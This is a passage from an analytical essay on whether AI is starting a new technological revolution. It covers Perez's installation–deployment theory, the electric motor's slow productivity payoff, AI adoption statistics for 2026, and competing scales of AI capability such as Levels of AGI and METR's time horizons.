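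All this looks like the end of an installation period. The Irish Times' *Brace for a crash before the golden age of AI* (2025) describes AI as still in the "manic installation phase" and quotes Perez: "I have not seen a golden age happening without a crash." She also warned that global debt, at more than three times the world's annual output, could make the next crash much worse. If a sixth revolution started in 2022, its frenzy has arrived after about four years instead of a decade or two. That is possible, because software companies can reach customers worldwide much faster than railway companies could, but it means changing the model's timetable.

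A crash wouldn't settle the dispute, because crashes are common in any industry that has to build a lot. *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI* (Warren and Gildea, 2026) draws on a study of nearly 800 technologies over three centuries. The study found about 200 booms that needed a physical build-out, and three in four ended in a bust, with share prices falling by a median of 58% within three years of the peak. British bicycle makers went through a bust in the 1890s and American nuclear power did in the 1970s, and neither industry started a technological revolution.

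Warren and Gildea find that AI resembles the past busts in two ways: investors can buy shares in companies that do nothing but AI, and outside money, much of it borrowed, is funding construction. It differs in that it already has customers. They estimate that revenue from AI infrastructure covers 143% of the yearly cost of the data centres now in service. To cover the cost of those that companies have committed to for the next two years, revenue would have to grow 64% a year, or about 2.7-fold in total. That is slower than AI revenue has grown recently, but much faster than most industries ever grow.

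### A turning point that began in 2000

Technology shares crashed in 2000. In March 2002 the economist W. Brian Arthur used Carlota Perez's theory to predict that the golden age of computing "has yet to come", in a passage quoted on her website. When Wladawsky-Berger asked Perez over the following years whether deployment had begun, she kept answering that it hadn't, because neither the crash of 2000 nor that of 2008 had corrected the financial system enough. In February 2011 she said that the world was between the installation and deployment periods, with the overinvestment already behind it, according to *Interviews and Podcasts* on her website. She still placed the world in the turning point in a 2020 podcast and again in October 2025.

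The turning point has now lasted 26 years, about as long as an installation or deployment period is supposed to take. Revolutions usually last 40 to 60 years, so this one, which is 55 years old counting from the first microprocessor in 1971, should be near its end. Perez acknowledges that both the installation period and the turning point are the longest on record. She blames governments, which responded to the two crashes with easy money and let speculation continue. She isn't committed to a date for a golden age, because she rejects technological determinism and thinks golden ages depend on political choices.

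That is consistent, but it makes the scheme very hard to refute. If a golden age arrives, it counts as a successful prediction, and if it doesn't, governments can be blamed for failing to do their part. Any further crash can be treated as the one that ends installation, even though Perez thought in 2011 that the overinvestment was over. Silverberg made a similar complaint about Schumpeter's cycles, which became "possibly unfalsifiable" because Schumpeter said they had no fixed length.

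The AI boom could still test Perez's theory. In her sequence, each revolution follows the deployment of the previous one, so a sixth revolution that began before computing had its golden age would break the pattern. People who think AI has already started one therefore need to argue that, contrary to Perez's view, computing has already been through deployment. This argument isn't absurd, since Battelle and most other industry observers had long assumed that the internet was well into deployment. A long, widely shared boom with no crash and no major reforms would be harder for Perez to explain.

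## General-purpose technologies and the delay between invention and use

Perez attributes the delay before a golden age to governments and finance. Economists who study general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the computer, find another cause inside firms, which often have to reorganise their work before a new technology makes them much more productive. American factories took about forty years to do this with electric motors. If AI follows the same course, it could be very capable for a long time before it changes the economy much.

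### Three criteria

In the 1990s, the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg proposed the usual criteria for a general-purpose technology. It spreads to most sectors, gets better and cheaper for its users, and makes it easier to invent and produce new things. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005) note in *General Purpose Technologies* that most technologies do all three to some extent, so general-purpose technologies differ from others in degree. By their measures, electricity spread faster and more evenly across American industry than information technology did, but computers improved far more, with prices falling at least 100 times as fast as the price of electricity.

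David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, worried that economists were using the label "general-purpose technology" too freely. One list included the waterwheel, lasers and the factory system, and they doubted that history had been long enough for so many separate revolutions. They suggested that some of these might be parts of a deeper breakthrough. This is close to Perez's view of AI as part of the computer revolution.

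AI does best on improvement, since the length of software task it can finish has been doubling every few months.

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that about 40% of businesses in the information sector used AI in May 2026, compared with 34% in finance and insurance and 14% in retail. This use is widespread but may be shallow, because a shop whose owner drafts emails with a chatbot can count the same as a bank that has rebuilt its operations around AI. Jovanovic and Rousseau used a stricter measure for electricity, the share of each industry's horsepower that came from electric motors. They date the start of the electrical era to 1894, when that share reached about 1% in the median industry. The equivalent for AI would be the share of work it does, which surveys of firms don't measure.

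The evidence on new inventions is mixed. Lambert (2026), in *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, mentions OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. But he also observes that AI has not given most people very tangible new goods, whereas earlier industrial revolutions gave them cheaper clothes, preserved food and indoor plumbing. So far AI has helped with invention mainly in mathematics and software. It qualifies as a general-purpose technology, but we can't tell from that how soon it will matter.

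### How factories adopted the electric motor

In the late 1980s the economist Robert Solow joked that people could see computers everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The economic historian Paul David replied that electricity had once looked just as disappointing. His paper *Computer and Dynamo* compares the computer with the dynamo, an early electric generator, and argues that economists have to judge such technologies over decades.

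Devine, in *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*, describes the power system that electric motors replaced. In a typical nineteenth-century factory, one steam engine or water wheel turned metal shafts that ran the length of every floor, just below the ceiling. Leather belts carried the power down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The whole network turned all day even if only a few machines were in use, and a broken shaft could stop work in an entire room.

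Electric motors entered factories in about 1883, a year after Thomas Edison began selling power, and manufacturers used them in three ways:

1. In line shaft drive, a large motor took the place of the steam engine and turned the same shafts. At a Connecticut textile mill, one motor drove 1,200 looms.
2. In group drive, which spread from the 1890s, each motor turned a shorter shaft for one group of machines. General Electric's plant in Schenectady had 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting.
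3. In unit drive, each machine had its own motor, and the shafts disappeared.

Most of the benefits came with unit drive. Manufacturers could put machines in the order the work required, on a single floor, in a lighter building that no longer had to hold up heavy shafting. They could also rearrange one department without shutting down the rest.

Devine's figures show how late the benefits came. In this table, both productivity columns start at 100 in 1879:

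| Year | Electric share of factory power | Output per hour | Output per unit of capital |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1889 | Under 1% | 127 | 78 |
| 1899 | 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Between 1899 and 1919, electricity's share of factory power rose from 5% to 53%, but output per hour grew only 1.2% a year. Output per hour then grew 5.6% a year over the next ten years. Output per unit of capital fell until 1919, partly because many firms added motors to the equipment they already had.

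David and Wright attribute the slow start largely to old factories that still worked. Scrapping them didn't pay until electricity from utilities became much cheaper, after about 1914, and investment conditions became favorable in the 1920s. Architects and engineers also had to learn how to design the new plants, one building at a time, according to *The Dynamo & the Computer*, an online summary of David's 1990 paper.

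Electricity was only one cause of the surge. The war and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired, and workers stayed longer. According to the summary, David could tie about half of the acceleration statistically to electric motors. The forty-year delay is therefore a poor guide to AI, since it depended on how long mill buildings lasted and when immigration stopped. The order of events, in which more than half of factory power became electric before the large gains arrived, is a better guide.

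### The productivity J-curve

Firms that adopt a general-purpose technology also reorganise, spending time and money on training, new procedures and better-organised data before these raise output. Statisticians miss much of this investment because no one sells it. They count the hours that people spend on it but not what those hours produce, so measured productivity falls below its true level. Once the new procedures raise output, measured productivity rises above its true level, because statisticians count the extra output but not the investment behind it. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson called this pattern the productivity J-curve.

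Here is a made-up firm with 100 workers, each producing one unit a year. For two years, ten of them stop producing and redesign the firm's procedures, which makes everyone else 10% more productive after one year and 20% after two:

| Year | Workers producing goods | Goods produced | Goods plus value of the redesign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 90 | 90 | 100 |
| 2 | 90 | 99 | 110 |
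| 3 | 100 | 120 | 120 |

The last column values the redesign work at the goods those ten workers could have made instead. Measured by goods alone, the firm's productivity falls by 10% and then rises by 21% in the final year. When the redesign work is included, productivity never falls, and it rises by 9% in the final year.

History fits this pattern fairly well. Jovanovic and Rousseau found that productivity grew more slowly early in both the electrical and the computer eras than in the decades before them. But the second slowdown began more than ten years before the first microprocessor, so computers can't have caused all of it.

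Under this theory, weak productivity figures are hard to interpret. A firm investing heavily in new procedures and a firm wasting money on a useless tool can look the same for years. Researchers can tell them apart by measuring the reorganisation directly, and the Census Bureau has begun to ask firms about training and workflow changes.

### Augmentation, automation and reconstruction

In *From Augmentation to Reconstruction*, Rothschild, Hofman and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) divide this reorganisation into three stages, using schools as one example. In augmentation, a teacher uses AI to draft a lesson plan but still decides everything. In automation, AI writes the lesson plans and tests and helps with the marking, while the school runs as before. In reconstruction, the school changes its structure so that AI follows each student's progress and continuously adjusts the lessons.

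Augmentation spreads quickly because it fits into existing work, but it also gains less. A faster draft still waits for the same approvals. Most current use is of this kind, and Rothschild and colleagues think four things hold back reconstruction:

- Firms don't yet have good ways to audit agents, limit what they may do, or decide who is liable when they fail.
- Much of firms' data is in a form that machines can't reliably use.
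- Office systems assume that a person is reading the screen and filling in the form.
- Established companies can afford to rebuild but would rather improve what they have, while new ones want to rebuild and often can't afford it.

They expect competition to break the last deadlock, once some new firm shows that a rebuilt workflow is better. This is plausible, and it could happen faster than in the 1920s because changing a workflow requires no construction. But David saw that a firm can put off the redesign indefinitely, because its data and procedures don't physically wear out the way mill buildings did, eventually forcing their owners to replace them.

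### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor drew on this history in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025). They argued that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity and the internet did. They call AI "normal" despite these very large effects because, in their view, it is a tool people can keep under control and institutions will largely determine its effects.

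Narayanan and Kapoor separate four stages that people often run together. Narayanan's slides for *AI as Normal Technology* give each its own way of measuring progress and its own speed limits:

| Stage | What happens | How to measure it | What slows it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invention | Researchers develop new methods, such as large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd onto the same ideas |
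| Innovation | Companies turn methods into products | Studies of how much a product helps its users | Making a capable system reliable |
| Adoption | People and firms start using the products | Surveys | Learning to use them, and safety |
| Diffusion | Organisations and society adapt | Economic statistics | Changing organisations, laws and norms |

A result at one stage is weak evidence about the next. A model that passes the bar exam, for example, has shown a capability, but lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Official projections still show the profession growing for decades. Narayanan thinks a job may be more than a set of tasks.

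The stages also feed back into each other. Narayanan argues that AI has learned what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing, which requires people to use it. Self-driving cars took decades for this reason. The argument is strong for cars and hospitals, where mistakes hurt people, but weaker for programming and mathematics, where a model can learn from automatic checks without users.

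Narayanan and Kapoor give decades as their median forecast, without probabilities. The argument for such a long period is mostly historical. The four stages don't imply it by themselves, because someone could accept all four and still expect each to take a year.

### Use and productivity in 2026

The Census Bureau has the longest official series on AI use by American firms. In September 2023, 3.7% of firms had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services, and by late 2025 about 10% had (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*). The Bureau then began asking about AI use in any business function, which immediately raised the figure to about 18%. With the broader question, the share rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% around the start of October 2026 (Kent Applied, *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*).

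If that growth follows an S-curve with a ceiling of 100%, half of American firms will be using AI around the end of 2028. Electric motors took about ten years to go from 25% to 53% of factory power. This comparison overstates AI's progress, because a firm is counted if it uses AI at all, while the figures for motors measure the share of power they supplied.

Large firms are more likely to use AI than smaller ones. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Willison (2026) finds that about 41% of firms with at least 250 employees use it. According to Allen (2026) in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, such firms make up less than 1% of American firms but employ 56% of the workers. Counting workers instead of firms therefore gives much higher adoption rates.

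Payment records also give a high figure. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026. The data come from the payments company Ramp, though, and cover the 85,000 or so businesses in its records, which may not be typical. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, compares this figure with others and concludes that there is no single adoption rate:

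| Group | What counts as use | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American workers, November 2025 (Allen) | Used generative AI at work every day in the past week | 12% |
| American firms, autumn 2026 (Kent Applied) | Used AI in the past two weeks | 24.6% |
| American workers, November 2025 (Allen) | Any use of generative AI at work | 41% |
| Businesses in Ramp's data, September 2026 (Benaich) | Paid for an AI product that month | 55.9% |
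| American workers, November 2025 (Allen) | Work for a firm that has adopted AI | 78% |
| Respondents to a McKinsey survey in 97 countries, mid-2026 (Benaich) | Their organisation regularly uses AI in at least one function | Nearly 90% |

Figures on how deeply firms use AI are lower and give a better indication of where AI stands. Of the American firms that use AI, 57% use it in three or fewer business functions, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a paper based on the Census survey. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten executives said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

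Hours of use give a rough idea of how much AI could raise productivity. Narayanan's slides cite an estimate that generative AI accounted for 0.5 to 3.5% of American work hours and raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which assumes a 25% saving of time during the hours people use it. At 1.5 hours in a 40-hour week, the same saving would raise productivity by about 0.9%. The executives expected a gain of 1.4% over the next three years, so their forecast is modest but not absurd. However, hours of use are becoming a worse measure because a person can now spend ten minutes giving an agent a task that would have taken a day.

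AI's effects should appear last in national productivity figures. Frey (2026) reports in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution* that American output per hour grew at an annualised rate of 1.8% in the last quarter of 2025. But a measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that adjusts for how hard people and machines are worked grew only 0.2% over the year.

Newer figures are stronger. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on 8 December, puts annualised productivity growth in the third quarter of 2026 at 4.9%, up from a first estimate of 3.6%. Productivity grew 2.4% over the year, and about half of that growth came in that quarter. Reuters' *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (2026) notes that the quarterly figures are volatile. Productivity has grown 2.3% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5%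 a year between 2007 and 2019. Part of that improvement predates ChatGPT, and none of these figures is adjusted for cyclical effects. They are therefore weak evidence for an AI boom, though they do make Frey's 0.2% look less settled.

Frey expects AI to raise productivity less than the computer boom of the late 1990s and early 2000s did, when output per hour grew about 3% a year. He expects this because people have to spend some of the time AI saves on checking its work, which he calls a verification tax. In one large study, an AI assistant made customer support staff 14% more productive, because their tasks were standard and the answers were easy to judge. In a trial by METR, experienced programmers working on their own projects took about 19% longer with AI tools. That trial used tools from early 2025, so it is weak evidence about current agents. Checking could still become a bigger problem,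 because an agent that works for longer produces more to check.

### The case for a short delay

One of the three main arguments for expecting AI to spread much faster than electricity did is that it can reach users over existing networks. Electrification was slow partly because utilities had to build power stations and run cables to homes and factories, whereas ChatGPT reached more than 1.2 billion weekly users in about four years.

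The spread of coding agents since late 2025 also shows that a profession can change quickly. Rothschild and colleagues name programming as one of the first fields to show signs of reconstruction, with people moving towards choosing problems and editing the results. But programming is unusually easy to rebuild because it has three advantages that a hospital lacks: its materials are already machine-readable, programmers can test the output automatically, and they know how to change their own tools.

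The third argument is that AI could speed up AI research without being widely adopted, because the company that develops a new model can use it the same day. In *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario, most of the acceleration happens this way inside one company.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer the first argument by saying that access is only the beginning. Narayanan notes that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that it took up only a small share of work hours. On AI research, they answer that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the system. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) write that AI can't remove such limits just by improving its own design, and that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. They also point to Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. His 2021 forecasts of the technology were very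 accurate, but he has conceded that his forecasts of its social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction.

This reply works well for medicine or law, where a better model still needs trials, licences and someone to take responsibility. It works less well for AI research, because AI companies can use new models in their own laboratories with little outside approval. If their research sped up enough, a much better technology would be available to other firms before they had adapted to the current one. Those firms might still be slow to use it, so AI research could accelerate within a few years while the wider economy took decades to adapt.

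Narayanan and Kapoor say they tried to make predictions that would show whether AI is behaving like a normal technology. Their view rests on the long chain of causes between a capability and its effects, not on any particular effect, so they don't treat a disappointing model as support for it, and a very capable model wouldn't refute it. Evidence against it would include AI having large effects before organisations adapted, or overcoming the external limits by itself. They call the core of the thesis a very weak claim that many readers find almost tautological. That makes it easy to accept, but their forecast that AI's effects will take decades needs separate evidence.

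### Telling slow diffusion from a short delay

How deeply firms use AI is a better indicator of the delay than the share of firms using it, since electric motors already supplied half of factory power before productivity took off. If most adopters still confine AI to three or fewer functions in 2029, diffusion is slow, but if agents are by then running whole processes in ordinary firms outside the software industry, the delay is short.

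It would also help to know whether the technology or the firms are limiting adoption. If firms' use of AI jumps soon after better models appear, they were mostly waiting for the technology, and rapid progress will shorten the wait. If use grows at the same pace regardless of new releases, the firms themselves are limiting adoption. AI use in coding looks like the first case so far, while the steady rise in the Census figures looks more like the second.

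Another test is where productivity grows. David and Wright found that productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 groups of manufacturing industries in the 1920s, and that the industries that electrified more got more out of their capital. AI's effects should likewise appear first in finance, professional services and information, and then spread. Manufacturing productivity fell 0.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026 while productivity in the wider business sector rose 2.4%, but this gap isn't good evidence yet because manufacturing productivity had barely improved since 2007.

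The executives forecast a gain of 1.4% over the three years to early 2029, or less than half a percentage point a year. If the firms that use AI most have gained several times that by then, and the gain remains after adjusting for the business cycle, it will be hard to argue that AI is diffusing as slowly as the electric motor did. A result near 1.4% would fit slow diffusion, although it could also mean that firms were still paying for the reorganisation.

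## Scales of AI capability and where current systems fall

A technology can be very capable long before firms make much use of it, so researchers and AI companies have built scales for AI alone. Nearly all of these scales measure AI against people, and many lead up to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do the whole range of mental work that people do. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, came up with it independently in 2001.

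### Ladders towards general intelligence

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed "Levels of AGI", which compares a system's performance with that of skilled adults. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel give the main thresholds in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025):

| Level | Performance |
| --- | --- |
| 0, no AI | – |
| 1, emerging | About as good as an unskilled person, or somewhat better |
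| 2, competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3, expert | 90th percentile |
| 4, virtuoso | 99th percentile |
| 5, superhuman | Better than everyone |

The levels apply both to narrow systems, which do one clearly defined kind of task, and to general ones, which do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, is a narrow system at the virtuoso level. The general systems of 2024 had reached only the emerging level. Autonomy has its own scale, because people can choose to use even a superhuman system only as a tool.

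The percentiles depend heavily on which adults count. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) supports the framework's treatment of generality and autonomy but argues that the link between percentiles and levels is underspecified. Suppose one adult in a hundred can program. A system that programs better than 99% of all adults may still be worse than every programmer, so it could rate as virtuoso or barely emerging, depending on the comparison group. DeepMind also has no fixed procedure for revising the levels or choosing the tests, so it can change either when a decision depends on them.

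According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected instead that "narrow" and "general" were too crude. They proposed five grades based on the number and variety of tasks a system has mastered. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) had already added a "broad" column between "narrow" and "general".

OpenAI's scale goes by the role an AI can fill. Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that the company had shown its employees five levels:

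1. Chatbots hold a conversation.
2. Reasoners solve basic problems as well as someone with a doctorate and no tools.
3. Agents spend several days acting on a user's behalf.
4. Innovators help to invent things.
5. Organisations do all the work of an organisation.

These levels are easier to picture than percentiles but harder to test, because they have no passing score. AI also need not reach them in order. A system can help prove a new theorem, which is level 4 work, while still failing many tasks that take a person a few hours. Morgan had a similar problem classifying the ancient Britons, who had iron but lacked the institutions he expected to go with it.

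### Ten abilities and one score

The computer scientist Dan Hendrycks and colleagues tried to make AGI something people can calculate. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), they defined it as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They started from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a psychological model that divides human intelligence into broad abilities. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), they left out six physical or sensory domains and made ten abilities from the rest. Each is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI:

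| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Adding the scores treats the abilities as substitutes, so someone who could form no new long-term memories would lose only ten points, even though they would struggle to hold most jobs. If Hendrycks and colleagues had multiplied the scores instead, both models would have scored zero. Economists have a similar disagreement about whether the tasks AI can't do will limit the gains from the ones it can.

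GPT-5 also got full marks in mathematics in 2025, before AI began to resolve famous open problems. The score can't reflect that later progress because the scale stops at the level of a well-educated adult. A newer model could raise its total only by improving in other abilities, such as memory and vision.

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose testing a system on ten faculties and giving the same tests, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. The system would receive a percentile for each faculty rather than a total score. The faculties include attention, social cognition and metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking). They measure speed separately because it depends partly on hardware, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues make it a tenth of the score.

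Nobody can yet draw a reliable profile of this kind. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the existing tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and they illustrate the method with three hypothetical systems.

### Tasks measured in human hours

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced METR's time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, using two existing collections of tasks and 66 new, shorter ones. They found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. The measure has no top level and doesn't list the parts of intelligence.

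METR runs an agent six times on each task and then fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures. The curve is an S-curve running downhill, since longer tasks are generally harder:

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^k)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a skilled person, h is the 50% time horizon, and k controls how sharply success falls as t increases. When t equals h, t/h is 1 and p is 50%. The 80% horizon is the task length at which p is 80% on the same curve.

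The philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simpler rule in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). If an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, its success rate halves each time the task gets longer by h, so p = 2^(−t/h). For an agent with a 40-hour horizon, the two formulas give:

| Success rate | Longest task, logistic curve with k = 1 | Longest task, half-life rule |
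| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| 80% | 10 hours | 13 hours |
| 99% | 24 minutes | 35 minutes |

Under either rule, an agent that completes a week's work half the time is nearly certain to succeed only on tasks of about half an hour. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks.

The horizon measures how difficult a task is, though people often misread it as the time an AI can work alone. Success also varies among tasks of that length, rather than being a 50% chance on each one. On tasks close to its horizon, GPT-5 always solved about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR's skilled testers were new to the projects, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new employee two hours, and someone who knew the code would finish sooner.

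Equal multiples of the time a task takes humans do not add equal difficulty for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks hardly get more difficult for AI between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the progress since GPT-4's four-minute horizon was therefore relatively easy.

Other critics think the measure understates AI's abilities, because METR averages the times of people who succeeded and ignores those who failed. ErnestScribbler found that including failed attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47%. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* compares AI's success rate with people's and finds much steeper growth. It defines the horizon as the task length at which people start to do better than the AI, so an AI that was more reliable than people at every length would have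 an infinite horizon.

### Milestones inside AI companies

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, defines milestones by what an AI company would be willing to give up. At the first, Automated Coder, the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines the next, Superhuman AI Researcher, as the point at which the company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

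Both definitions compare AI without people to people without AI. A company that had reached either milestone might still do best using people and AI together, so neither definition implies that its staff are useless. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines a stricter milestone, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which an AI reaches when it matches or beats the best human experts in nearly every kind of mental work.

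It is hard to say how close the first milestone is. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, write that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They prefer coding uplift, meaning how many times faster engineers work with AI. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate puts the milestone at 20 times. Because an uplift of 1 means no help at all, they track uplift minus 1, which has to reach 19. The distance left depends on whose estimate of the present uplift is right:

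| Estimate of present uplift | Uplift | Doublings of (uplift − 1) still needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR study, early 2026, highest figure | 1.2 | 6.6 |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | 2 | 4.2 |
| Survey of Anthropic staff, April 2026 | 4 | 2.7 |
| Informal reports from Anthropic staff, November 2026 | 12 | 0.8 |

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives the last figure, which may cover research as well as coding. METR thinks its figure is too low, because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Lifland and colleagues suspect that company staff overestimate their gains. The figures also come from different months and models, but they differ so much that the present position is almost as uncertain as the forecast.

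Two companies have published their own milestones. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher.

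Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* measures how much of the company's research and development is done by AI. It sorts this work by degree of automation and graphs how the share at each degree changes over time. By September 2026, Claude was leading 26% of the work, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

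A share like this can rise without AI taking over anyone's work. Suppose AI leads 10 of 100 tasks, and the staff then give it 22 new tasks that were not worth doing before. Its share rises from 10% to 26%, although people still do everything they did before. The share also does not measure how much each task matters. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators check its figures, which would help with accuracy but not with these problems.

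### What frontier models can do in late 2026

The best evidence of very high ability comes from mathematics, including OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem. Epoch AI found that AI progress had sped up mainly in mathematics and programming. Both fields suit reinforcement learning because computers can check the answers.

AI does less well on tasks where success is a matter of judgment. According to Faisal, METR rated the evaluations that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 designed for its researchers "borderline above the bar". Every model had been "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, but the improvement was not enough for METR to use the designs. Newsroom America reports that models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. It is much harder to train models for such tasks because the value of a new evaluation or a philosophical argument depends on what informed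 people think of it.

AI agents' performance varies even within programming. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures for its own research work. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs and 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models).

On this evidence, frontier models fall in these places:

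| Scale | Place in late 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Levels of AGI, narrow | Virtuoso or superhuman in parts of mathematics |
| Levels of AGI, general | Competent at many text-based tasks, but arguably not yet at "most" non-physical ones |
| OpenAI's levels | Agents in general, innovators in mathematics |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' score | 57% for GPT-5, the newest model in the 2025 paper |
| METR's 50% time horizon | About a working week |
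| AI Futures Project milestones | Short of Superhuman AI Researcher; distance to Automated Coder disputed |
| Anthropic's automation graph | Claude leads 26% of research and development |

The general level is the hardest to assign because it depends on which tasks count. On short written tasks alone, these models could reasonably be rated competent, or even expert, but they would probably stay at emerging if the tasks also included learning a new job over several months.

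### Can one level describe an uneven system?

Averages hide weaknesses, as GPT-5's score shows. Judging a system by its weakest ability avoids this problem but can be unfair to AI, since people's abilities are uneven too. If Burnell and colleagues' ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would beat the median in all of them. The faculties are related, so more people would, but still far fewer than half. A system that met this standard would therefore be better rounded than most people, but a system could change the economy a great deal without meeting it.

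A profile describes an uneven system better than a level does, but a company or government can't use it to judge whether the system has crossed some important line. They can use the AI Futures Project's milestones for this, because each milestone is based on performance in a whole job. An AI can be poor at some parts of coding and still count as an Automated Coder if it is good enough at the others to be worth more than the human engineers.

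Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI has equal units, as the Celsius scale does, so nobody can say whether capabilities are growing exponentially or levelling off. Capability levels avoid part of this problem because they only need to be in order. A system can be past "competent" without anyone knowing how far "competent" is from "expert". But when one model is better at mathematics and another at vision, even their order depends on how much each ability counts.

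Tests also become less useful as AI systems improve. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks in January, the number that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment and colleagues' November update added much longer tasks, partly restoring the test's ability to measure the most capable systems. But most of the human times for these tasks are estimates, because timing several skilled people on a week-long task is slow and expensive. The newest horizons, which matter most for forecasts, are therefore the least certain.

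A high score may not mean useful work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* discusses the criticism that METR's tasks are unrealistic, and METR found that agents did much worse when graders judged the whole result instead of running an automatic test. OpenAI's figures also support this concern. If its agents complete 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours, their 50% horizon on that work is at most about four hours, or a tenth of a working week.

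The gap is even wider at an 80% success rate, where the horizons on real work are about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Naam considers the objection that some of these tasks may have been impossible. Under the logistic curve above, the 80% horizon would halve if a tenth of the tasks were impossible. If slightly less than a fifth were impossible, it would fall 33-fold, enough to explain the entire gap at OpenAI.

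However, impossible tasks do not explain the 46% well. Even if a fifth of the two-to-four-hour tasks were impossible, agents would have completed only about 58% of the others, while the same curve with a 40-hour horizon predicts 93% for a three-hour task. Part of the remaining difference may come from how each organisation measures time, since a task that takes three hours for an OpenAI researcher who knows the project could take one of METR's testers a day or more. The rest is probably due to agents' weakness on messy work.

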